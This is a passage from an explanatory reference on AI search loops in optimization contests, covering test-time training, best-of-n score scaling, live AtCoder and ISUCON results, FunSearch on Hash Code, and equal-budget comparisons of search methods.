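In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train a small model that only suggests changes, while a much larger model with fixed weights writes the code. Training takes less compute because the small model's suggestions are short. The rewards may also be more informative, since a good idea is less likely to get a low reward because of a bug in the code.

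On ahc058, this system scored 850,082,731, the highest of the AI results compared and 0.2% above ALE-Agent's winning score. This was again a retrospective result. The contest run was not repeated with an untrained adviser, but on a problem about packing irregular pieces, the system scored 84.9 with an untrained adviser and 91.9 with a trained one. Replacing GLM-5.2 with gpt-oss-120b as the model that wrote the code had a slightly larger effect, lowering the score from 91.9 to 83.2. With gpt-oss-120b, the run cost about $120, compared with $283 for a TTT-Discover run that scored 83.7.

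*HarnessTTT* (2026) trains a model that proposes changes to the scaffold. *MELD* (2026) trains several agents at once, each with its own changes to the weights. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) extends TTT-Discover with a method for keeping the attempts diverse.

### A different model at the end of the run

After AlphaEvolve solves a problem, anyone with the same models and scaffold can try them on another. TTT-Discover retrains its model during the search, so the version that wrote the best program may exist only as a by-product of that run. It would be misleading to say that gpt-oss-120b scored 567,062 on ahc039, because that score came from a version that had trained on ahc039 itself. The released model's best result in 25,600 independent attempts was 554,171.

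Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrain the model to find one solution and don't try to make it better at other problems, so what it learns may be useless elsewhere. The programs it writes can still be widely useful. They trained on running times from one type of graphics processor, the H100, and the resulting TriMul code also ran about twice as fast as the best human entry on another type, the A100.

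Wang and colleagues tested whether the training transfers to other problems. They trained their small model on circle packing for 150 steps, froze its weights and used it to search on other problems. It did considerably better on average than the original model, and often as well as models trained on those problems. The improvement could have come merely from learning to write edits in the required format. To check this, they trained a model on one of the other problems with rewards only for correct formatting, and it did no better than an untrained one. The transfer test used a single trained model, taken from the best of three runs, and the new problems were also mathematical constructions in the same scaffold, so it provides little evidence about transfer to something like an AtCoder contest.

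*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) takes the more conventional approach of training and testing on different contests. The researchers trained models on 12 AHC problems from AHC047 onwards and tested them on the older ones in *ALE-Bench*. A higher score after training must therefore come from something the model learned that also helps on problems it did not train on.

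## How scores rise with the number of attempts

Retraining the model, as in TTT-Discover, raises the chance that any one program will be good. A loop can also keep the same model and have it write more programs. If the programs are independent, meaning that one's result doesn't affect the others, the benefit of writing more can be calculated with basic probability.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

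1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 0.001 probability of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% in 100 attempts and 63% in 1,000. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 attempts.

That formula suits goals that a program either meets or misses, such as beating a record. A contest loop instead keeps the highest of many scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of n lies E(n) standard deviations above the average, where

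E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single score falls below x. The integral covers every possible best score x, with one program scoring x and the other n − 1 scoring less. It can be evaluated in one line of code, as *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) demonstrates. The expected best of 10 scores is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, rising to 2.5 for 100 scores and 3.2 for 1,000.

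Imajuku and colleagues consider the number of programs that o4-mini and ALE-Agent wrote unrealistic for a person, even in a contest lasting weeks.

| Entrant or system | Programs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a four-hour contest | up to 12 | 1.6 |
| o4-mini in the plain loop | 100 | 2.5 |
| ALE-Agent on the benchmark | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| TTT-Discover | 25,600 | 4.1 |
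| FunSearch | 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The last column assumes the programs are independent, which is not true of any of these searches, so it shows only the effect of making more attempts. Under that assumption, the best of a million attempts would be three times as far above the average as the best of a dozen. If the evaluator is noisy, some of that distance is selection bias.

### Trading attempts for a better model

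Suppose model A writes programs for ahc006, the courier problem, that score an average of 1.4 million points with a standard deviation of 50,000. Model B's programs average 1.45 million with the same standard deviation.

| Programs from B | B's expected best (thousands) | Programs A needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,450 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,527 | 110 |
| 100 | 1,575 | 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 1,612 | 52,000 |

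More attempts can make up for a weaker model, but the number needed rises steeply with the target score. Very high scores are rare for both the weaker model (A) and the stronger one (B), and the higher the score, the rarer it is for A compared with B.

A wider spread of scores also raises the expected best score. Model C averages 1,375 thousand, less than A, but has a larger standard deviation of 75 thousand. A single program from C is usually worse than one from A, but with four attempts each, C's expected best score is slightly higher. With 100 attempts, it reaches 1,563 thousand, about what A reaches with 1,000. A would rank above C in a test that gives each model one try, but a contest loop would do better with C.

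On *ALE-Bench*, many attempts by a weaker model also beat one attempt by the strongest. Imajuku and colleagues gave 22 models essentially one try at each of the 40 problems, with retries only if the program failed. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average performance of 1,044 at $0.73 per problem. GPT-4.1 mini, a much cheaper model, averaged 769 in that test but reached 1,217 in the four-hour loop, at $2.14 per problem.

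The number of attempts doesn't explain all of the gain, though. Judging by the cost of each response, GPT-4.1 mini gave roughly 270 responses per problem, o4-mini 150 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70. The loop raised GPT-4.1 mini's average performance by 448 points, o4-mini's by 679 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 520. GPT-4.1 mini made the most attempts but gained the least, probably because it used the feedback less well.

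### Small gains in score, large gains in rank

Suppose 800 equally skilled people each write 12 programs, and one more entrant of the same skill writes 1,000. Each of the 1,012 programs written by this entrant and any one rival is equally likely to be the best, so the entrant beats that rival with probability 1,000/1,012, or 98.8%. On average, 9 or 10 of the 800 people will finish ahead of the entrant. With 12 programs, the entrant would expect to finish around 400th. The chance of winning the whole contest rises from 1 in 801 with 12 programs to about 1 in 11 with 1,000.

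A small rise in score can produce this jump in rank. If the programs' scores have a standard deviation of 1%, going from 12 attempts to 1,000 raises the expected best by 1.6%. Real entrants differ in skill, which makes the effect smaller, but scores near the top of a contest are often close together. In AHC058, 2.5% separated ALE-Agent in first place from an annealing program that would have come 46th.

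### What the formulas leave out

Programs from the same run tend to resemble each other. Suppose three-quarters of the variance in scores comes from the choice of overall method, and all 1,000 programs in a run use the same method. Only the other quarter of the variance remains within the run, which halves the standard deviation. The expected best score is then 1.6 of the original standard deviations above the average instead of 3.2, about the same as for a dozen programs that each chose its method independently.

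Attempts that build on each other can do much better than the formulas predict. If each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of improving the current best program by 5,000 points, 100 attempts gain 25,000 points on average and 1,000 gain 250,000. The gain is proportional to the number of attempts as long as improvements stay equally easy to find. Usually they get harder to find, so later attempts add less on average.

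Whether it is better to continue one attempt or start several depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches under a fixed budget. Separate attempts helped most on medical and general-knowledge questions, which the models answered without tools. They helped least on tasks where the model works with files and programs over many steps, which are closer to a programming contest.

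Both formulas also assume that the loop can identify its best attempt, which is easy with a contest scorer. In one test, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers without telling them whether any was correct. On most benchmarks, solve rates were lower when the researchers counted only the first or last answer than when they accepted any correct one.

More attempts don't help if the model never proposes the right idea. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. If every issue had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 27 attempts would have been enough to fix 99% of them. The chances must therefore have varied widely between issues, and they were probably close to zero for many of those left unfixed.

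Differences in success chance between problems also change the shape of the curve. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by the same factor with each new attempt. But if the problems in a test have success chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after n attempts is 1/(n + 1), so it takes 9 attempts to get down to 10% and 99 to get down to 1%. Brown and colleagues found a similarly slow improvement as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines where such curves come from.

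Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, apply the idea to optimization. Both work at METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree, where a person can reach every apple but an agent can reach only the lowest share, λ. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on the person and the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples, the share left on the tree is

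λ exp(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) exp(−r_H x_H).

Suppose the agent can reach 60% of the apples and picks five times as fast for the same money, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.2.

| Units of money spent | Found by the agent alone | Found by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 18% |
| 2 | 52% | 33% |
| 4 | 59% | 55% |
| 5 | 60% | 63% |
| 10 | 60% | 86% |

The agent leads at first, and the person overtakes it at about 4.5 units. Doubling the agent's budget from 2 units to 4 adds only 7 percentage points, because a second run mostly finds what the first one found. The best way to split 5 units is to give the first 1.8 to the agent and the other 3.2 to the person, which finds 74%. The model leaves out discoveries that make others easier, so it suits a collection of separate speed-ups better than a chain of ideas. A newer AI model would also reach higher, which corresponds to a larger λ.

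### Model calls, processor time and hours

Each attempt takes model calls to write the program, processor time to test it, and elapsed time. ALE-Agent generated 1,000 programs for one benchmark problem within a four-hour limit. The model calls cost about $100, and the tests, run 13 at a time, used up to 36 hours of processor time.

These budgets can't fully replace each other. More money lets a loop make more calls in parallel but not more in sequence, so the length of a contest limits how many improvements can build on each other. In other projects, such as the processor prefetchers, testing is the bottleneck.

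Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get them stuck. *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) describes a program, built outside any contest, that solves more levels than any other published solver on both standard test collections, including 24 that no program had solved before. Over 14 days, Healey directed a Claude Opus 5.5 session and about 430 subagents, which the session started for particular tasks, and wrote none of the code himself.

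The model use would have cost about $3,500 at the usual price per call, though Healey was on a $100 subscription plan. Research, verification and benchmark runs took 15,000 vCPU-hours (hours on one virtual processor), equivalent to about 45 virtual processors running day and night for two weeks. At the per-call price, the model use cost 35 times as much as in ALE-Agent's run on one contest problem, but the processor time was hundreds of times greater. A solver can use its whole time limit on a level it fails to solve, so with a ten-minute limit, 100 such levels can take almost 17 hours on one machine.

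The agents could not edit the verifier, which replayed every solution move by move. Healey also tested each new rule for abandoning hopeless positions on 2,632 known solutions and caught two faulty rules this way. The figures do not include his own attention. He chose the goals and the ground rules, and did about half of his work by dictating into a phone.

### Agents and people over longer times

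RE-Bench, which METR introduced in 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. According to Stanford HAI, the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems.

METR's staff had expected the agents' scores to level off with more attempts, but joelbkr reports in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that they kept rising. Scores within a single long attempt did usually level off. But RE-Bench agents could see their scores, so a scaffold (the software around the model) could run many short attempts and keep the best. The agents were therefore weak over long periods partly because they used the time poorly, and a better scaffold could reduce this weakness without changing the model.

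More recent agents still do well when given little time. In a personal experiment, *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, GPT-5.4 worked for about two hours on a test Anthropic designed for job applicants. The aim is to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. GPT-5.4 got it down to 1,523 cycles, while the best human result in two hours was 1,790.

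Agents stop improving at widely different points. On the coding tasks in *AREX-2* (2026), the AREX-2 agent scored 54.4 after one hour, 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five, and was still improving. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped improving after two hours, at 44.7. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents typically stopped improving after about nine hours, then spent much of their remaining budget on retries, debugging and experiments similar to ones they had already run.

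A short time limit can make an agent look incapable. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write training data for other models. One agent, kimi-k3, scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. On the hardest of the three task groups, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.44.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gain more from large token budgets (tokens are the small pieces of text that models process). On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added just 0.3 points.

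Agents also often stop before they have to. The two agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) could check their budgets at any time, yet both finished having spent less than half of their money for model calls. In one run, the agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and never changed course again, although it had 110 hours left. Stopping early probably affected the *ALE-Bench* results too. On the ten lite problems, o4-mini reached an average performance of 1,411 in the plain loop, at $7.22 per problem. In OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, it reached 859 at $2.26 per problem, and Imajuku and colleagues take the lower spending as a sign that it often quit early.

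Apart from the two-hour test, these newer experiments don't give people and agents the same tasks for the same length of time. They show that some agents can now use more hours productively, but not whether people would still overtake them at 32 hours. Longer live contests, such as AtCoder's two-day final in 2026, are better suited to testing that.

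## Results in live contests against human experts

Each entrant in a live contest gets one chance at a new problem, so the model can't have seen the solutions during training, and its builders can't run it several times and report the best result. But a live result usually comes from a single problem, and the company entering the system decides how much to reveal about it.

Sakana AI's ALE-Agent won AHC058, a four-hour contest. OpenAI's agents have competed in longer contests against stronger opponents at AtCoder's annual finals in Tokyo.

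### The 2025 heuristic final

The heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals admits only the 12 programmers with the best results over the previous year, according to Creative Collaboration's *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (2025). On 16 July 2025, the finalists had 600 minutes for one problem, "Group Commands and Wall Planning". AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) lists the standings with and without an agent from OpenAI, which sponsored the event.

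All entrants used identical hardware from AtCoder and had to wait five minutes between submissions, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). That hardware almost certainly didn't include the computers running the model, which needs far more computing power than a contestant's machine has.

The agent ran without human help for the full ten hours, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It started strongly, lost the lead, caught up again and fell behind for good near the end. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, won with 1,812,272,558,909 points. The agent finished second with 1,654,675,725,406. Dębiak had hardly slept during three days of competitions.

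His lead was 9.5%, which heise online calls narrow. ALE-Agent led AHC058 by only 0.08%, but percentage leads from different contests aren't comparable because each problem has its own scoring formula. Squaring every score, for example, would turn a 9.5% lead on one input into a 20% lead without either program getting any better.

AtCoder's Yoichi Iwata thought OpenAI's model excelled at raw optimization but lagged behind people in creative heuristics, according to Particle.news' *Human Programmer Edges Out OpenAI Model by 9.5% in AtCoder Finals*. He had a similar view of ALE-Agent. In its statement about the final, which Creative Collaboration reproduces, OpenAI mentions improving solutions through trial and error.

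OpenAI did not name the model, which heise online describes as specially adapted and comparable to o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had already released. There is no public account of the scaffold, how many programs the agent tested or how much computing power it used, so nobody outside the company can tell how many trials the agent needed to come second, or how many more it made than Dębiak.

### Two days in 2026

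The July 2026 heuristic final lasted two days, and AtCoder stopped submissions from 22:00 on the first day to 08:00 on the second. It offered a first prize of 1,000,000 yen, plus a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen if the winner also beat OpenAI's agent.

No human contestant matched the score of OpenAI's agent, even though the organizers had picked a problem designed to help people succeed. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak said that OpenAI "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the agent's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. His guess is easier to interpret than a percentage because it doesn't depend on the scoring formula.

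The extra time makes this result more informative than a win in a four-hour contest. In RE-Bench, AI systems led at two hours but people led at 32. If people generally overtake agents given longer, they should have done so in a two-day final on a problem chosen to favour them. The agent won instead, but this was only one problem, and the overnight break may have helped it. It is unclear whether OpenAI's agent kept testing programs on its own machine through the night, which would have given it ten extra hours of work while the finalists slept.

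The improvement since 2025 doesn't show what OpenAI changed. The two contests had different problems and lengths, and the company had a year between them to improve both the model and the software around it.

### The algorithm division and the question of a shared system

The day after the heuristic final, OpenAI also competed in the algorithm division. Entrants in that division must find exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems, so it isn't an optimization contest. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter it the year before.

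The system solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the best human scored 4,300 and that none of the 12 finalists solved problems C or E. After two hours and several attempts, the AI had solved neither D nor E, and it needed about three hours for D. Dębiak said that such systems used to either find a solution quickly or get nowhere, and that this one had moved beyond that stage.

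Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system during the livestream. It consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, and a small harness that let it use more compute during the contest. It had no internet access. In tests on earlier contests, it had typically solved every problem in under an hour. He said that OpenAI's system from six months earlier could not have solved most of these problems.

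Minaiev's description suggests that OpenAI relied little on elaborate scaffold code, but it doesn't show how many attempts the system made. Even a harness as small as the seven-line loop at the start of this reference could make thousands of model calls.

He gave this description during the algorithm division, and The Decoder reports it only for that system, so it may not apply to the heuristic win. Understanding AI refers to OpenAI's "models" in the two competitions without saying whether they were the same. OpenAI may have used one system for both, or a different harness for the heuristic final, where every program gets a graded score and a loop can build on small improvements. OpenAI has not said which, so the heuristic entry's model, harness and internet access remain unknown.

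### ISUCON2026, where everyone could use AI

ISUCON is a Japanese contest in which teams make a deliberately inefficient web service run as fast as possible. The 2026 contest was scheduled to run for eight hours on 31 October, with teams of one to three people (ISUCON, 2026). The evaluator is a benchmark that simulates users for about a minute and awards points for each action the service completes correctly.

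The service in 2026 was a photo-sharing network with servers in three regions, and every message between regions took an extra 100 milliseconds. The benchmark scored each type of action by multiplying the number completed by a point value and a regional factor, which was 1 for Asia and 1.5 for Europe and America. Fast responses also brought in more users, because a simulated user who could post within 0.25 seconds invited two friends for the next day, while one who waited two seconds or more invited nobody.

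The organizers of ISUCON2026 placed no restrictions on AI. *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, by whywaita (2026), one of the problem's designers, explains that they considered a ban but decided that it would be practically impossible to enforce and that the fastest team should win by any means. Many people preparing for the contest had found that agents could quickly beat the winning scores on past problems, and the organizers worried that the event would become a test of how much each team spent on coding agents.

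The organizers therefore tried to ensure that reading the code would not be enough. Entrants had to study logs to identify abusive users, and some important data was visible only on the servers. Because of the regional delay, entrants also had to decide where to keep each piece of data. The organizers left out a fault found in nearly every earlier contest, querying the database once per item instead of once for the whole list, partly because agents now fix it instantly. They wanted to reward judgment about which bottleneck to tackle and when.

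Of the 856 teams that registered, 662 completed at least one benchmark run. The winner, who goes by kawasy, is a former chief technology officer of Wantedly. He had spent more than three months developing a harness, which then ran for all eight hours without intervention. These details come from *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* ("Apparently Claude Code won ISUCON2026") (laiso, 2026), which summarizes kawasy's own accounts. Laiso admits that the title is clickbait.

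kawasy ran the standard version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside his own loop, with prepared prompts for each stage of the work and a separate agent to audit it. Some other teams built more complicated systems with many agents. During months of preparation, kawasy tried different sets of tools on past ISUCON problems, wrote new practice problems, designed the evaluation loop and drew on research such as AlphaEvolve. laiso considers this preparation the essential part and suspects it cost a lot in model use and servers.

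The agent had no help during the contest, but it used months of human work on that type of contest. The other teams could use the same coding agents, so the result doesn't compare AI with people working without it. It shows that an autonomous agent in a well-prepared harness could beat teams whose members could intervene.

### What the runner-up's log adds

ichyo (2026), in *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記*, describes in detail how the second-placed entry reached 475,546 points. ichyo labels the post as AI-generated, but it gives times and scores for each stage and links to the code. The entry began with Claude Code, running the model Opus 5.5, and a prepared prompt. One subagent read the original program and wrote a specification of what it did. Another designed a new program from that specification and the contest manual alone, so that the slow original wouldn't influence it.

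| Time | Main change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10:16 | none (original program) | 3,628 |
| 12:28 | full rewrite with all data except images in memory | 92,537 |
| 13:23 | work spread over more servers, faster image signatures, quicker copying between regions | 273,384 |
| 15:11 | immediate rejection of invalid uploads | 323,454 |
| 16:18 | logins handled within the user's region | 394,038 |
| 16:39 | less waiting for the disk when recording logins | 466,166 |

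ichyo mostly watched and occasionally asked a question, such as why one of the servers was idle, and some of these questions led to the next improvement. For about two hours after 13:30, the score stayed near 300,000. The agent was speeding up image checks and reducing processor use, which by then were no longer the bottleneck. ichyo then discarded the earlier analysis, brought in OpenAI's Codex as a second coding agent, and started again from the access logs and measurements.

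The logs showed that many points came from users who repeatedly logged in, looked at old photos and logged out. Faster cycles produced more points, but most of each login was spent waiting for another region. Codex proposed and implemented changes that cut the average login from 141 to 45 milliseconds, and the score rose by 44% within about an hour of the restart. ALE-Agent had the same weakness of improving parts of a program that hardly affected the score. In this case, re-examining the data corrected the problem, and the person decided when to do that.

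The entry made only 82 benchmark runs. Each took about a minute, so even continuous testing, one run at a time, would have allowed fewer than 500 in eight hours. ALE-Agent's benchmark runs, by comparison, involved about 1,000 programs. Nobody could therefore win this contest by scoring thousands of complete versions, though agents could test parts of the service separately.

The first two entries ended up with similar designs. Both removed the database, kept copies of the data in memory on every server and sent changes through one server that put them in order. The organizers had expected the best solutions to keep data in memory within each region, and laiso calls several of the winner's decisive changes fairly classic. As in AHC047, the agents seem to have done well by implementing known ideas thoroughly.

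The student team that came 36th, with 211,213 points, also planned to leave reading and writing code to AI. In practice sessions, it had aimed to move everything into memory. During the contest, some data had to stay consistent across regions, so the team decided to read mainly from the database (pirosiki, 2026, *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした*). That choice probably explains part of the gap to the leaders, which suggests that teams needed a good overall design as well as a capable agent.

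### When to stop a noisy benchmark

The final order at ISUCON also depended on luck. ichyo's entry scored between about 410,000 and 500,000 with the same code. Only the last run counted, so a team with a good score had to decide whether to keep it or run the benchmark again and risk a lower one.

ichyo treated the scores as draws from a bell curve and used a stopping rule. With k runs left, the entry should stop if its current score exceeds V_k, where V₁ is the average score and

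V_k = E[max(X, V_{k−1})].

Suppose run scores average 460,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000. With one run left, the entry should keep any score above 460,000. The threshold rises to about 464,000 with two runs left and about 466,300 with three, because there are more chances to do better.

The last six runs scored 464,451, 446,763, 468,954, 470,650, 452,697 and 475,546, and ichyo stopped there. The third-placed team had 464,395, slightly more than the average of those six runs. If ichyo had stopped one run earlier, the entry would have come fourth. Before the contest, kawasy had prepared a similar stopping tool that used the score history and the time remaining. Both took advantage of selection bias, which the rules allowed because the last run decided the result and there were no fresh final tests like AtCoder's.

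### FunSearch on past Hash Code rounds

In two other cases, people wrote a working solution and used a search loop to improve one part of it. In *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) retrospectively applied FunSearch to all eight online qualification rounds of Hash Code from 2015 to 2022. Google used to run this contest for teams of two to four people.

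For each round, the researchers wrote a greedy program, usually about 200 lines long, with a simple function for scoring the possible next steps. FunSearch then evolved that function with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Some problems involve two kinds of choice, so the researchers added a switch to indicate which kind the function was scoring. They could also revise the greedy program after seeing what FunSearch produced.

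In the 2015 round, entrants had to place servers in the rows of a data centre and assign each to a pool. The goal was to keep as much capacity as possible in the worst-off pool if any one row failed. The program scored 348 with the simple function, which favoured servers with high capacity for their size. After two hours of evolution it scored 405, enough for second place, and after a longer run 413, enough for first.

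The evolved programs would have ranked in the top 1% in all eight rounds and beaten the winning team in five. The real contest lasted four hours, and the researchers estimated that a strong team could write the greedy program in two, leaving two for FunSearch. In that time it evaluated about 10,500 programs on average. With this limit, the results would still have qualified for the finals in six rounds.

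The size of the improvement depends partly on how weak the starting function was. In one test from the 2018 round, on assigning rides to self-driving cars, the score rose from 3.5 million to 11.7 million in two hours. The original function took the first ride it found and refused any ride the car would reach early. The evolved version let the car wait and chose the nearest suitable ride. A competent programmer could have made both changes. A longer run added only another 5%.

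In a 2021 test about traffic lights, the simple function already scored 70% of the final total, because the greedy program around it was elaborate. FunSearch's main contribution was a formula for how long each light stays green,

⌊(cars × streets/1000 + 0.1) × ln(cars + 1) + 1⌋,

where *cars* is the number that use a street and *streets* is the number that enter the intersection. At an intersection of three streets, one with 100 cars gets a green light for 2 time steps and one with 500 cars gets 10. This raised the score from 1,019,868 to 1,463,336. A more intricate formula from a longer run added only 0.2%.

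Hash Code entrants see the actual test inputs and submit outputs instead of programs. FunSearch could therefore fit each function to one known input, and its score on that input was the contest score. The model may also have seen Hash Code solutions in training. Veličković and colleagues doubt that it simply recalled them, because the prompts contained only their own code and most of the best functions took a chain of at least 10 to 30 improvements. They don't compare FunSearch with other ways of tuning the scoring function, so the results don't show how much of the gain required a language model.

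To address the worry about training data, Veličković and colleagues also tried ahc039, the fishing problem, which AtCoder posed after the model's release. Their greedy program built the polygon from square cells, and FunSearch evolved the function that chose the next cell. On the 150 inputs used in the search, the program scored 541,173. On 1,500 fresh inputs, it averaged the equivalent of 528,285, even though the final version also tried several cell sizes and kept the best polygon. The lower score would have placed it between 9th and 17th. This ranking is an estimate on a variant of the problem, but the fresh inputs make it better evidence of general skill than the Hash Code scores.

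### ShinkaEvolve in a winning human team

The second case comes from the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, a live contest that sets no limits on team size, programming languages or tools, including AI. Entrants had to map an unknown maze from ambiguous hints, using as few queries as possible. Team Unagi came first. Akiba (2025), a team member who works for Sakana AI, describes how the team used the company's ShinkaEvolve.

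The team expressed everything it knew about the maze as a logical formula and used a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true. One member wrote a good first version, but it was too slow for large mazes. The team gave that code to ShinkaEvolve, with the solver's running time as the score to minimize. The 320 trials cost about $60 and cut the running time from 2.86 seconds to 0.44 for a maze of 18 rooms, and from 127 seconds to 13 for 24 rooms. The team could then solve mazes of 30 rooms, which it had not been able to do before.

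The most important change was to how the formula represented connections between rooms. The original had variables for statements such as "door 1 of room A leads to door 2 of room B". ShinkaEvolve added variables for the simpler statement "door 1 of room A leads to room B". If each of 24 rooms has six doors, a given door could lead to any of 144 doors but only 24 rooms. The solver can determine which room a door leads to before it determines which door. Team members later applied the same idea by hand to another problem.

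Here the loop contributed a new idea as well as better settings for an existing one. But the team had already chosen the SAT approach, written the code and decided that its running time needed improving. The team also developed other heuristics and the testing software. Akiba says the speed-up contributed significantly to the score, but there is no estimate of where the team would have finished without it.

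The table sets these results beside ALE-Agent's win in AHC058.

| Event | Time | What people supplied | Result | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 10 hours | scaffold, undisclosed | OpenAI 2nd, 9.5% behind on points | model, scaffold and computing |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | 2 days | scaffold, undisclosed | OpenAI clearly 1st | whether it shared a system with the algorithm entry |
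| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 7 hours | small harness | OpenAI 1st, 8,300 points to 4,300 | number of attempts |
| AHC058, 2025 | 4 hours | scaffold and domain knowledge | ALE-Agent 1st by 0.08% | effect of each component |
| ISUCON2026 | 8 hours | harness developed over three months | autonomous entry 1st | effect of the preparation |
| ICFP 2025 | live contest | strategy and working code | Team Unagi 1st | placing without ShinkaEvolve |
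| Hash Code, 2015 to 2022 (retrospective) | 2 hours or more | greedy programs | ahead of the winners in 5 of 8 rounds | effect of training data |

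## Changing the search while the model stays the same

A contest entry combines one model with one search, so its placing can't show whether a simpler search would have done as well. Researchers can find out by keeping the model and the budget fixed and changing only the search. ALE-Agent's ablation didn't keep the budget fixed, because its widest search cost nine times as much as the narrow one. Gideoni and colleagues, who ran the AIME experiment on noisy scores, made this comparison at equal budgets on mathematical bounds, AtCoder problems and machine-learning competitions.

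### Two simple baselines

They wrote two deliberately simple search methods. The first, independent sampling, repeatedly sends the model the same prompt, runs every program it returns and keeps the best, so no program influences any other.

The second, sequential conditioned sampling, lets later programs build on earlier ones. On the mathematical problems it worked like this:

1. Request 20 programs with the basic prompt and run them.
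2. For each new program, pick three at random from those that ran successfully in the latest generation, and add their code and scores to the prompt.
3. After 20 new programs, treat them as the latest generation and return to step 2.
4. After ten generations, set the best program aside and start again from nothing, for six rounds in all.

The sequential baseline draws three programs at random, ignoring their scores. If all 20 programs run, the best one has a 15% chance of appearing in each prompt and a 4% chance of appearing in none of the next 20 prompts. By contrast, FunSearch picked the better group 99.3% of the time in the bin-packing example. Any preference for good programs in the baseline has to come from the model, which is given the three scores and can use them to choose which programs to imitate.

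Independent sampling has no settings of its own and the sequential baseline has three, while ShinkaEvolve has tens.

### Nine mathematical bounds at $20 each

The comparison used nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. ShinkaEvolve stood in for AlphaEvolve, which is closed-source. All the methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same short prompts, which contained little advice. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, enough for ShinkaEvolve to generate 500 to 800 programs. The AlphaEvolve column is only for reference, since its budget was probably much larger.

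| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
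| Distance ratio, 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

All three methods found the same bound on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while the sequential baseline beat it on four and lost on three. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because running all three methods on one problem cost more than $70. With so few runs, the four-to-three result is no evidence that the sequential baseline is better, but it does suggest that ShinkaEvolve's more complex search gave it no large advantage at this budget.

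The researchers probably ran ShinkaEvolve properly. Two of them had worked at Sakana AI, which developed it, and one of its creators helped with the runs. They also changed its default settings, which were not competitive. OpenEvolve did worse on average than ShinkaEvolve and the baselines, even with the newer GPT-5.2, but it failed to run on three of the nine problems.

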